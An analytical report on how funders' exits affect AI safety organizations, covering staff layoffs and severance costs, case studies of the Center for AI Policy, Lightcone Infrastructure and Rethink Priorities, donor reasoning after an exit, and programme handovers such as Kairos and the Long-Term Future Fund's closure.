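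Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* calls this the first detailed study of its kind that its writer knew of. The study is strong evidence that even a temporary gap in funding can end research careers, and that junior people bear most of the harm. It is less useful for predicting how many people an AI safety group would lose. A lapse in AI safety funding is usually permanent, which should make the damage worse, but a laid-off AI researcher probably has more alternatives than a laid-off biologist.

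### The US grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government terminated or froze thousands of research grants, often without warning. These cuts are more like a funder's abrupt exit than late renewals are, but the evidence on what happened to staff is weaker because most of it comes from surveys of lab heads.

The Boston Globe (2026) and a polling firm contacted nearly 4,000 NIH-funded scientists, and 367 completed the survey. Most had delayed hiring, and a third had laid off workers. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* notes that the respondents were all in Massachusetts. The survey counts labs, so a lab that laid off one technician counts the same as one that laid off everyone. The scientists hit hardest may also have been more likely to respond.

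The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) went to more than 36,000 members of scientific societies but produced only 977 usable responses. Respondents reported lost jobs, withdrawn offers and hires they could not complete. Of the 490 faculty members invited to take part in *The ship is going down and we are powerless* (Mastej, Do and Salles, 2025), 277 responded, a much higher rate. One was closing a lab after more than 20 years. Another spent two months finding emergency money to support students through the summer after their training programme had to stop. These accounts show how cuts affected staff, but they don't measure how many people lost work.

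Junior researchers also seem to have suffered most when the NIH terminated grants in 2025. Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined 2,291 terminated grants in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* and found that early-career researchers and women were hit hardest. Their data cover the grants, not what happened to people's careers afterward.

*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists about their plans shortly after the cuts began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Many people who intend to leave a field never do, so this probably overstates how many will go. But it suggests that abrupt cuts can discourage people who haven't lost funding themselves.

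Some NIH funding has come back after the cuts, though perhaps too late to keep some teams together. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, 35% said all their funding had returned and 27% said none had, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026).

### How AI safety jobs differ

A researcher who loses a job in AI safety probably has more places to go than most of these scientists did. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that will let FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, expand significantly. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the people behind the new fund are betting that a lot of money will soon reach a field with too few organizations to use it. AI companies also hire these researchers. Apart lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places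 where people have found jobs after taking part in its work.

Apart's list contains only successes, however, and a company that wants engineers to test its models may have no use for someone who ran a fellowship. Companies also cut safety jobs, so laid-off staff can't assume that companies will always have work for them. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes reported cuts to the OpenAI team that prepares for severe risks from its models, though OpenAI denied having disbanded the team.

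Short service is another difference. Fortune (2025) reported in February that most employees of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, were still on probation, which typically lasts a year, and so were easy targets for cuts. Nonprofits have different rules but a similar problem, because a new group may have been hiring for only a year when its first grant runs out. In Britain, employees normally have no legal right to redundancy pay until they have worked for an employer for two years. American law generally doesn't require private employers to pay severance at all.

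Independent researchers have even less protection. *Closing the LTFF* notes that the fund's remaining money can go to individuals as well as organizations. A person living on such a grant has no employer to give notice, pay severance or provide health insurance. The closest case among the 2025 terminations is a postdoctoral researcher at Emory University whose salary ended when the NIH terminated her fellowship programme (quoted in *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*).

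Losing a job can also force foreign employees to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, usually has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Many job searches take longer. ITIF, a technology think tank, reports that 13% of the NIH-funded researchers in STAT's survey said their labs had lost people to other countries. Funding cuts explain only part of that figure, because changes in immigration policy also contributed.

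### What money can buy

Severance is the simplest form of help. Apart's appeal budgeted $691,200 for eight people, or $86,400 each. At that rate, three months of severance for a team of ten would cost:

10 × $86,400 × 3/12 = $216,000

If the budget left out the employer's payroll taxes, adding them would raise the cost by about $16,500. A team of engineers paid $150,000 each would need $375,000. The other kinds of help cost much less, as the table shows. Only the table's first line uses real salaries, and the other prices are assumptions.

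| Help for a team of ten | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Severance | Three months at $7,200 a month | $216,000 |
| Health cover | $800 a month each for three months | $24,000 |
| Help with finding a job | $1,500 each | $15,000 |
| Immigration lawyer | $3,000 each for two people | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$261,000** |

In the United States, health insurance needs its own budget line because many people get it through their employer. Former employees can often pay to stay on the employer's plan, but not if the organization closes and the plan ends with it.

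Visa holders may gain more from paid notice than from severance. The 60 days normally start when employment ends, so someone who gets two months of severance has about two months to find a sponsor. If the organization instead spends the same $14,400 on employing that person for two more months, they have about four. The organization has to stay open for those months, which may mean running a small payroll after most of the work has stopped.

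Notice is useful to everyone else too. Tham and colleagues' interviews include accounts of staff leaving before the money ran out, and of a rule that people should get six months' warning. A director might reject such a rule for fear that staff would leave early. Promising severance reduces that risk, because people who know they will get three months' pay can afford to stay and see whether a new donor appears. In the earlier example, with a 40% chance of closure, the promise would have an expected cost of $86,400 for a team of ten.

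The promise of severance is worth little unless someone sets the money aside. Apart's budget, scaled up to ten people, comes to about $100,000 a month. A group with $600,000 in the bank could look for donors for almost four months before spending the $216,000 needed for severance. After five months it could pay each person about six weeks of severance, and after six months nothing. Directors who believe a grant is about to arrive will be tempted to keep operating.

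A departing funder could remove the temptation by paying the $216,000 as a separate grant for severance only, which the organization would return if it survived. This would cost less than a fifth as much as an exit grant covering the whole team for a year. The equivalent for an independent researcher is a final payment of three months' living costs. If a funder is leaving because it thinks the work is weak, this is probably the best use of its remaining money, since it helps the people without prolonging the project.

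### When moving on is a good thing

Some people think funders should worry less about the effects of an exit and let staff move to stronger groups, because generous exit funding can keep skilled people on less valuable work.

The argument is sound when the old project really is weak and its staff move quickly to better ones. But moving takes time, and some researchers may leave the field. Suppose a researcher would have spent two more years on the old project, and instead spends four months looking for a job and two more learning it. That leaves 18 useful months out of 24, so the new work has to be a third more valuable per month to make up for the lost time. If one in four such researchers leaves the field for good, the work of those who stay has to be 78% more valuable per month. A researcher who finds the new job during the notice period loses only the two months of learning, so a 9% improvement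 is enough.

Tham and colleagues' results fit poorly with the optimistic view. They studied delays in NIH funding, not NIH decisions to drop bad projects, yet people still left research. The fall in earnings also suggests that many of those who stayed in the country did not move to jobs that made better use of their skills, although pay is a poor measure of a job's value to society. It would be especially poor in AI safety, where moving from a nonprofit to an AI company may double someone's salary whether or not the new work makes AI safer.

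*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that when the US military cut its funding for university research in the 1970s, early-career scientists who had depended on it were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent. Yet the overall effect appears to have been less innovation in the technologies that drew on their science, because universities also trained fewer new scientists and produced less research. A field can therefore weaken even when the people who leave it do well. This lesson applies more to a large funder leaving a whole research area than to the closure of one small AI safety group, which is a much smaller shock.

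A team can also be worth more than its members are separately. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the empty lab of Eddy, a Harvard scientist who estimates that losing his funding set the lab back ten years. At 60, he doesn't expect to recover. He would like a younger computational biologist to take over, but Harvard has frozen hiring. Even if every member of his team found a good job, nobody would continue their joint work.

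To find out whether redeployment helps in AI safety, researchers would have to follow the staff of groups that lost a major grant and compare them with the staff of similar groups that kept theirs. The list should include everyone on the payroll when the funder made its decision, because a list made on the last day would omit the employable people who had already left. For each person, the researchers would need to know when they heard the decision, how long they went without pay, their visa status, and what they were working on two years later. They would also need to ask each new employer who it would otherwise have hired, since someone who takes a job from an equally good candidate adds little to the field.

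Nobody seems to have published a survey of this kind on the former staff of closed AI safety organizations such as Arkose or the Center for AI Policy, though a funder may have kept private records. Such a survey would be limited by the small number of people. Detecting an effect as small as the one Tham and colleagues found would take about 1,400 people in each group. With 50 in each, a study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 33% in the share of people out of work. It could still show how many had stayed in AI safety, which outsiders could partly check now from public career profiles.

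## What happens to the work, and does other money replace the grant?

Papers and code usually remain available after an organization closes, but its relationships and its staff's unwritten knowledge tend to disappear. Other donors can keep the work going if they know about it and don't take the original funder's exit as proof that the work was poor. After losing major support, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed, Lightcone Infrastructure shrank and now depends on public appeals, and Rethink Priorities replaced some of the money it lost.

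### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience and reached its full staff of ten in January 2025. Four months later its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would close unless it found money within 30 days. It needed about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000.

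Raising money had been easy the year before, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's salary took about one. In 2025 he approached eight funders and individual donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, without success, and CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He said none of them gave him a specific criticism of its work. Some saw better opportunities or had lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, and some had heard from other people that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

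Green-Lowe still had five possible sources of money, but they were too slow. One was due to announce its grants in June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund probably wouldn't pay until September or October. Keeping the whole team from the end of May to the end of September would have cost about $530,000. Even if all five sources had been generous, the money would barely have covered the year, so a donor who paid for those four months might have faced the same request again in 2026. Green-Lowe also decided against shrinking the team, because CAIP already had only two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress. Halving the staff in May would have made the cash last only about two months.

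CAIP's staff spent their last normal week finishing what they could. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the final issue of CAIP's newsletter, Kraus listed an estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost to implement, an article on how AI companies should test their systems, and a podcast episode that was almost ready.

Much of CAIP's work had no natural end. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and tried to see most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. They were following up on 15 proposals for that year's defence and spending bills. They had built a network of student groups at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn. No successor took over these relationships when CAIP closed. One employee compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar organization. These could save a new team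 months of drafting, but the team would still have to build its own relationships with congressional aides. Some of CAIP's lobbyists had worked on or around Capitol Hill for at least a decade, and they presumably took their own contacts with them.

One of two competing explanations for CAIP's closure is that the organization made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. A former employee who had blamed funders for the closure later gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders' thinking.

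The second explanation is that funders set too high a bar for advocacy. A weak research paper mostly wastes money, whereas bad lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help to pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. The same former employee thought these risks justified some caution, but less than funders showed. He was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding, and someone familiar with the field's finances told him their best guess was 2.5%.

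A small share doesn't prove that the bar was unreasonable, since there may have been few good applicants. Funders were also supporting other advocacy groups at the time. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several lobbying groups, including CAIP itself. This suggests that funders objected to something specific to CAIP rather than to advocacy in general. But CAIP differed from the other groups in its demands as well as its management, because it openly asked for stricter laws than most of them did. A better-run successor would fix the management problem but might still struggle to get funding because of its demands. If Green-Lowe's account is right, CAIP closed without its funders telling it whether the problem was its management or its demands.

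### Lightcone Infrastructure

When Lightcone appealed to the public in November 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank and expected its costs to exceed its income by about $158,000 a month. That left it with roughly five weeks of runway, about the same as CAIP. Lightcone also had a $1 million interest payment due the following March.

Lightcone Infrastructure had lost its support in stages. Open Philanthropy's split award of 2023 was meant to cover two years, but only $370,000 of it was for the work that Open Philanthropy was dropping. Lightcone had recently been spending about $8 million a year, enough to use up that amount in 17 days. Then Good Ventures ruled out any further grants, a decision that had more to do with its own limits than with Lightcone's results. Lightcone roughly estimated that it had kept only a sixth of its 2022 funding. Two of its three main funders, Open Philanthropy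 and the charitable fund of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone. The third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was still paying, but half of any money it recommended for Lightcone in future would go towards repaying an advance that Lightcone had needed for a legal settlement with FTX's estate.

Individuals filled part of the gap. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each. Lightcone's public appeal then raised over $2.1 million, short of its $3 million goal but just above the $2 million that Lightcone thought it needed to avoid closure or very deep cuts. By then, Lightcone's yearly spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. This fall overstates how much ongoing work it lost, because some of the earlier spending went to renovating Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley.

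Lightcone's finances have since become more stable, but it has little money to spare. In 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, leaving $400,000 for donors to cover. LessWrong and other projects needed another $1.7 million, and the delayed interest payment was $1 million. Donations came to almost exactly the $3.1 million required.

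Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed donations of $1,457,155 by June 2026, about $57,000 above that minimum, although the figure may leave out gifts made by other routes. Lightcone may also earn more from its own services now. Its new grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons, charges funders 3% of the money they distribute, which would be $450,000 to $750,000 on the $15–25 million that Habryka expected from the first round.

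Lightcone survived when CAIP did not because it had spent years serving people who could pay for its work. Many well-paid engineers and researchers read LessWrong or attend events at Lighthaven, whereas CAIP's main audience was congressional staff, who were never going to fund it. Donations to Lightcone are also tax-deductible in the United States, unlike donations to a lobbying organization such as CAIP. These advantages have little to do with which organization did more good. An AI safety group that writes technical reports for 50 specialists could be excellent and still raise very little from the public.

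### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities was in a safer position because it works on many subjects. When Good Ventures withdrew, Rethink Priorities lost funding for its research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and it believed it had also lost funding for its work on digital sentience. The organization could continue without this money, but the researchers working on these subjects still needed other funding.

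Replacement funding varied by project. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, committed to supporting the insect welfare work through 2026. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities said its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had found some money for digital sentience work, but no long-term commitments. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $166,000 for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team. The team could probably choose what to study, so this may have helped fund that work, but the recommendation didn't mention digital sentience.

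Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again in October 2025, so the temporary money may have sustained some of this research until then. Rethink Priorities hasn't published the amounts needed to check. A researcher with only a year of funding would also have had good reason to choose a different subject. Recording only whether the organization stayed open misses this kind of loss, because a large research group can continue operating after it drops the work its funder stopped supporting.

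### What outlasts an organization

Published papers, code and data are the easiest things to preserve. CAIP left 14 research papers and a complete draft bill that anyone can copy. But unless someone keeps revising the bill, it will become less useful as Congress and AI systems change. CAIP first published it in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to rely more on private auditors, hoping to win over Republicans.

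Software deteriorates faster. A program for testing AI models may stop working when the models or other software it depends on change. A dataset of test questions loses its value if the questions leak into new models' training data. If 30 research groups use a tool whose maker is closing, and each would need three weeks to replace it, they would lose 90 weeks of work in total. Maintaining the tool for a year with a half-time engineer would take 26 weeks of work, so a departing funder could reasonably pay the engineer's salary even if it wanted to fund nothing else at the organization.

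If Lightcone closed, Habryka planned to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but he didn't expect to keep the site running on a much smaller budget. Readers would still have the old essays but would lose the moderators, who face a growing number of AI-written submissions, and the programmers, who spent about eight months of staff time in 2025 rebuilding the site's code. Researchers who now use LessWrong to get quick criticism of new ideas would have to get it elsewhere.

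Some knowledge never gets written down. A researcher may remember which experiments failed for uninteresting reasons and deserve another try, and a lobbyist knows which aides are worried about AI but can't say so publicly. The best way to pass this on is to work with the successor for a while. At the average salary in Apart Research's appeal, $7,200 a month, a departing funder could pay two people to do this for three months for $43,200, but only if there is a successor before they take other jobs.

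### How other donors interpret an exit

Replacing a grant is harder when the funder that leaves is much bigger than the rest. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025, about ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. If Coefficient Giving dropped a tenth of that work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to spend its entire round to replace the money.

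A large funder's exit also affects what other donors believe. Suppose half of all AI safety organizations are strong, and a large funder with full-time staff judges them correctly 80% of the time. A small donor with no staff judges them correctly 60% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the funder. The funder drops an organization that the donor likes. If the funder dropped it for being weak, the chance that it is actually strong is:

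(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

If the funder left because of the organization's quality, the donor should trust the funder's judgment over its own impression and not give. But if the funder left for unrelated reasons, the chance that the organization is good is 60%, and a donor who reads the exit as a judgment of quality will probably turn down a good organization.

To see whether independent judgement would protect a strong organization from the large funder's mistakes, suppose four small donors remain and the organization needs money from at least two of them.

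| How the four donors decide | Strong organization survives | Weak organization survives |
|---|---|---|
| All copy the large funder, which is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |
| Each takes a quick look and is right 60% of the time | 82% | 52% |
| Each investigates carefully and is right 80% of the time | 97% | 18% |

Four donors who take a quick look rescue barely more strong organizations than the copiers, and they keep many more weak ones open. Four donors who investigate carefully rescue more strong organizations and keep fewer weak ones open. More donors therefore help mainly if they have the time and knowledge to check for themselves, and in AI safety they often don't. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had 200 or more applications, so an evaluator who spent the expected 30 hours on them would have had at most nine minutes for each.

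CAIP's experience partly fits this picture. Green-Lowe thought its reputation among donors had "quietly plummeted", and some who refused him were relying on what they had heard from others. Eight refusals would be strong evidence against CAIP if all eight donors had studied its work separately, but much weaker if several had heard the same rumour. The former employee who reviewed the closure didn't know of any funder that had dismissed CAIP without at least a brief evaluation, so rumour probably wasn't the only reason for the refusals. The donors who had paid after a half-hour call in 2024 hadn't investigated much either, which may be why CAIP's reputation could rise and fall so quickly.

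Lightcone had help that CAIP lacked. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented publicly on its first appeal. He said that because of Good Ventures' exit, his team had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety and that many readers could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best donation options.

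Rose also said that he didn't know what his team would have decided, had no strong view of Lightcone's newer projects, and suspected that extra money for LessWrong would bring sharply diminishing returns. His comment is less flattering than Lightcone's claim that all its previous institutional funders still think it highly cost-effective, but it is more useful to a donor, who could learn from it both that the funder's exit wasn't a judgment on Lightcone and what a knowledgeable critic would worry about. Nobody knows how much of the $2.1 million the comment brought in, but writing one like it takes a departing funder almost no effort.

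### Do exits diversify a field's funding?

Some people think a large funder's exit is healthy in the long run. While the funder stays, other donors may assume it will pay for anything good, and grantees have little reason to look for other donors. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Pollard reported that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Lightcone is the best example in AI safety. It now has a broad group of supporters and no longer risks a grant by hosting a speaker Good Ventures would dislike.

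However, a field's funding can look more diverse just because its largest funder has cut back. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $80 million of it from one funder. If that funder withdraws $10 million and other donors replace $3 million of it, the funder's share falls from 80% to 75%, but the field has $7 million less. Even if other donors replaced none of it, the share would fall to 78%.

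Looking only at the organizations that found new donors is also misleading, since the ones that didn't may no longer exist. CAIP already had several donors and still lost more than half its funding in a year. Having many donors protects an organization only if they decide independently. Raising money from the public also takes surviving organizations' time away from their work. Habryka's appeal for 2026 was almost 15,000 words long, and Lightcone will need something similar every year unless a large funder returns.

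A funder that wants its grantees to have more supporters can help attract them before it leaves, for example by matching donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to donations to Lightcone's 2026 appeal, up to $325,000. Matching gives new donors a reason to look at an organization while its future is still fairly secure. If few of them respond, the funder learns before it leaves that its exit will probably close the organization.

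### The new money from AI companies

The strongest reason to expect replacement money is the wealth that AI companies are creating. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and many of its 5,300 employees have become rich enough to make large donations. The company matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

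AI safety may receive only a small part of this. If the co-founders spent their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $280 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. At 20%, it would receive $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026. Nobody outside the group knows which share is closer to what they will give. The founders could also change their minds, since Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

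The money is also arriving too late for some organizations. Pollard notes that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. CAIP would have needed about $3 million to last from the end of May 2025 until the end of April 2027. Few donors would have paid that much to keep a struggling organization open in the hope that richer donors would appear.

Lobbying seems to be the work least likely to receive this money. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. Many employees are expected to give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people claim a tax deduction now and choose recipients later. These funds and company matching schemes often can't support lobbying organizations. Individual founders and employees can still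 donate to such groups directly, but they usually lose the tax deduction and the match. A new version of CAIP might therefore be almost as short of money as the old one, even though the field had become far richer.

Research independent of the AI companies could also miss out. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep much of its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the new fund for other kinds of giving. Employees may give generously to outside researchers, but they seem less likely to fund a group that campaigns for limits on their employer or publishes evidence that the company's products are dangerous. This is a guess based on incentives, and some donors act against their financial interest. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has funded groups that want to slow AI development, including CAIP.

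Lightcone said in December 2025 that new grant programmes for AI safety, such as those run by AI companies and the British research agency ARIA, could pay for research but not for shared infrastructure such as the forums and venues researchers use. It's much harder for a donor to tell what would have happened without a website that thousands of people read than to see what a study has produced. Wild animal research, by contrast, may do well, since Shorb expects considerable new support for animal advocacy.

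The new donors' wealth is also less varied than their number suggests. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic too, though they have moved their stake into a nonprofit. If Anthropic's share price fell by a third, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $37 billion, and an organization supported by Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and a dozen Anthropic employees would have several donors with less to give at the same time.

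Most of these people have never run a grant programme, so many will ask experienced grantmakers for advice. Coefficient Giving already recommends organizations to donors in its network. Berger said in a public discussion in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Even if it doesn't dominate funding, its opinions could become more influential as inexperienced donors look for guidance. An organization that Coefficient Giving has dropped would then have hundreds of potential donors, but many of them would ask the same few people whether to fund it.

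## What happens when a funder hands over a programme or closes?

When a funder closes or gives up a whole programme, all the affected grantees are left looking for a new funder at the same time. A funder that drops only one organization can still answer its questions, introduce it to other donors or change its mind.

AI safety has had three well-documented cases. In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most of the AI safety student groups it funded to a smaller organization called Kairos. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 with money left to distribute. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

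| | Open Philanthropy's university groups | Long-Term Future Fund | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | July 2025 | August 2026 | November 2022 |
| Successor on the day | Kairos, for AI safety groups | Transformative AI Fund | None |
| Money for applicants | About as much as before | About $3.7 million left to distribute | Promised grants left unpaid |
| Money already paid | No clawback | No clawback | Risk of clawback for two years |

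### The handover of university groups to Kairos

An Open Philanthropy programme paid student groups' running costs, such as food, room hire and publicity. Groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Open Philanthropy. On 22 July 2025, it closed the programme and announced that Kairos, a nonprofit that brings new people into AI safety, would fund most university AI safety groups.

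Open Philanthropy said it generally wanted to move its small grants elsewhere and had not previously found a suitable organization to take on these groups. It said its view of their value hadn't changed, but organizers did better with more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give. Eli Rose had explained the problem more fully seven months earlier in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024), when Open Philanthropy passed its effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He wrote that student groups take an unusual amount of energy to fund well and that his team had little other contact with their organizers. He linked the change indirectly to Good Ventures' wish for fewer strategies, but said that Good Ventures was not leaving the area.

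Effective altruism groups had three weeks to send Open Philanthropy their last applications. AI safety groups had little reason to expect the July announcement, because Rose had told them that their funding would not move. Kairos gave organizers 15 days, until 6 August, to apply for its new Pathfinder Fellowship, and many universities were on summer holiday at the time. Groups that missed the deadline could still apply to Kairos at any time of year for funding without mentoring. Neither organization's announcement explained what would happen to applications still pending at Open Philanthropy.

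A similar switch had happened before, when the EA Infrastructure Fund announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* that it would stop taking most university group applications "effective immediately". It sent organizers to CEA and to Open Philanthropy's programme, which was then new, but promised to tell any group that applied to the wrong place where to go instead.

Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised that the standard for acceptance and the amounts of funding would stay similar. New groups would get $500 at first, then funding based on a budget they drafted with an experienced organizer. Open Philanthropy had paid into organizers' bank accounts. Kairos instead gave groups without a legal entity a card with a spending limit, through a host charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). This arrangement made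 the organizers' taxes simpler. Kairos hadn't settled how to pay graduate students for their time when it launched the fellowship, but a later call for applications by Topaz invited them to apply for a stipend.

Some groups had no successor funder. Open Philanthropy's programme had also covered student groups on biosecurity and forecasting, but Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directs only effective altruism and AI safety groups to new funders. Organizations with full-time staff can use Coefficient Giving's general application form. A commenter on Rose's December post asked what would happen to forecasting clubs and got no answer there. The gap was probably small, since Rose said AI safety groups received the vast majority of the programme's money that didn't go to effective altruism groups. Still, biosecurity groups were relying on volunteers a year later. In sharmaayushmaan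 (2026), *Launch a biosecurity group on your campus*, a member of CEA's groups team offered to mentor founders, but only in a personal capacity.

Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduate organizers at the end of 2024, when it handed over the effective altruism groups. Its surveys had found that stipends made organizers more motivated and led them to work longer hours, but that other students often disliked the idea of paid organizers. Commenters quoted rates from its website of $21 to $27 an hour for American undergraduates. At those rates, an organizer who worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks would have earned $6,300 to $8,100, which could easily be more than the group's whole budget for expenses.

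The Centre for Effective Altruism did not take over paying part-time organizers, though it was considering offering some pay in future. One organizer replied that a grant from Open Philanthropy had been the most important factor in starting a group, and feared that only well-off students would now be able to lead one. Others pointed out that most student societies manage with volunteers. The groups lost this money because of a decision about pay, and a successor that promises to match current funding won't restore what the old funder has just cut.

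### How the arrangement has worked

Kairos kept the programme going. According to Kairos, the first round after the handover, in autumn 2025, supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries. By 2026 Kairos was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester. It had started with 15, but those were in its earlier mentoring scheme, and Open Philanthropy was funding other groups at the time, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth since the handover.

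It's harder to tell whether organizers now get the closer attention the move was meant to give them. In January 2026 Kairos had only three staff, who also ran a large research training programme. Later that year it had 12 and was hiring people to work on student groups, more than a year after taking the groups on. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students start new groups, praises Kairos's mentoring but says Kairos doesn't yet have the capacity to search for founders. The criticism is more informative than the praise, because Kairos pays for the initiative. The initiative counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

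After the handover, the groups still depend indirectly on their old funder. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes. A student group that once needed only Open Philanthropy's support now needs Kairos to fund it and Coefficient Giving to keep funding Kairos. If Coefficient Giving stopped, more than a hundred organizers could lose their support at once. They would probably hear after Kairos did, so a funder that hands a programme to a regrantor should give the regrantor enough notice to warn its grantees.

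### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* and warned that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

When the fund started in 2017, few others funded AI safety work. Other grantmakers now run large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, so applicants need the fund less. The managers had also found work they thought was more useful than running the fund. One of them, Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

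Parikh was frustrated by legal and reputational limits too. CEA housed the fund, and many of the grants he most wanted to make were awkward for a charity, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy. These grants took up a lot of CEA's time and exposed it to risk, and he noticed he was starting to consider only what would be easy for CEA. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it. The Transformative AI Fund also belongs to CEA, so its team may run into the same problem, although CEA is trying to make such grants easier.

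Parikh gave the new team the money but not the old name, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and the new team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. An old name can mislead donors into funding people they know nothing about. But a new name makes fundraising harder at first. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it hasn't evaluated the new fund and so doesn't currently recommend it.

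### Where the fund's money and applications went

The managers thought they owed it to past donors to spend the balance using the judgement those donors had trusted, so they decided to direct up to three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, themselves. Most of this was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where Parikh and Habryka were both evaluators. The other quarter, about $900,000, was a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund.

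*Lightcone Commons* lists a contribution of about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. If that figure is final, about $800,000 was left for the fund's own remaining applicants. Because they used the platform, the managers also didn't have to lower their standards to spend the money quickly.

Sending the money to a platform run by one of the managers was an obvious conflict of interest. Lightcone waived its 5% fee, worth about $100,000 on $2 million. A reader welcomed the waiver but said favouritism was the bigger danger, because many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. This objection is fair, and the waiver doesn't address it. People outside the field would be less biased but also worse at judging the work, so the practical remedy is for evaluators to declare their connections and stay out of decisions about close friends.

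The fund treated applicants fairly well. Its managers had asked them for permission to share their applications with other funders. When applicants agreed, the managers almost always transferred their applications to Lightcone Commons, so they didn't have to apply again. The fund also kept considering these applications for its own remaining money, and could pass promising ones to the Transformative AI Fund, in which case it would tell the applicants.

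Some applicants may have gained. Tentative contributions to the first round totalled about $24 million, more than eight times what the old managers had left to distribute. But applicants faced more competition and had to wait. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations by about 23 October, and funders then had two months to pay, so some of the money might not arrive until late December. Lightcone Commons has since confirmed that funders have decided the first round's grants.

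Grantees who had expected a renewal got less help. The closing announcement has instructions for people with an application under way, but none for people whose grants were due to run out later. Nobody seems to have published how many of these grantees there were or what happened to them.

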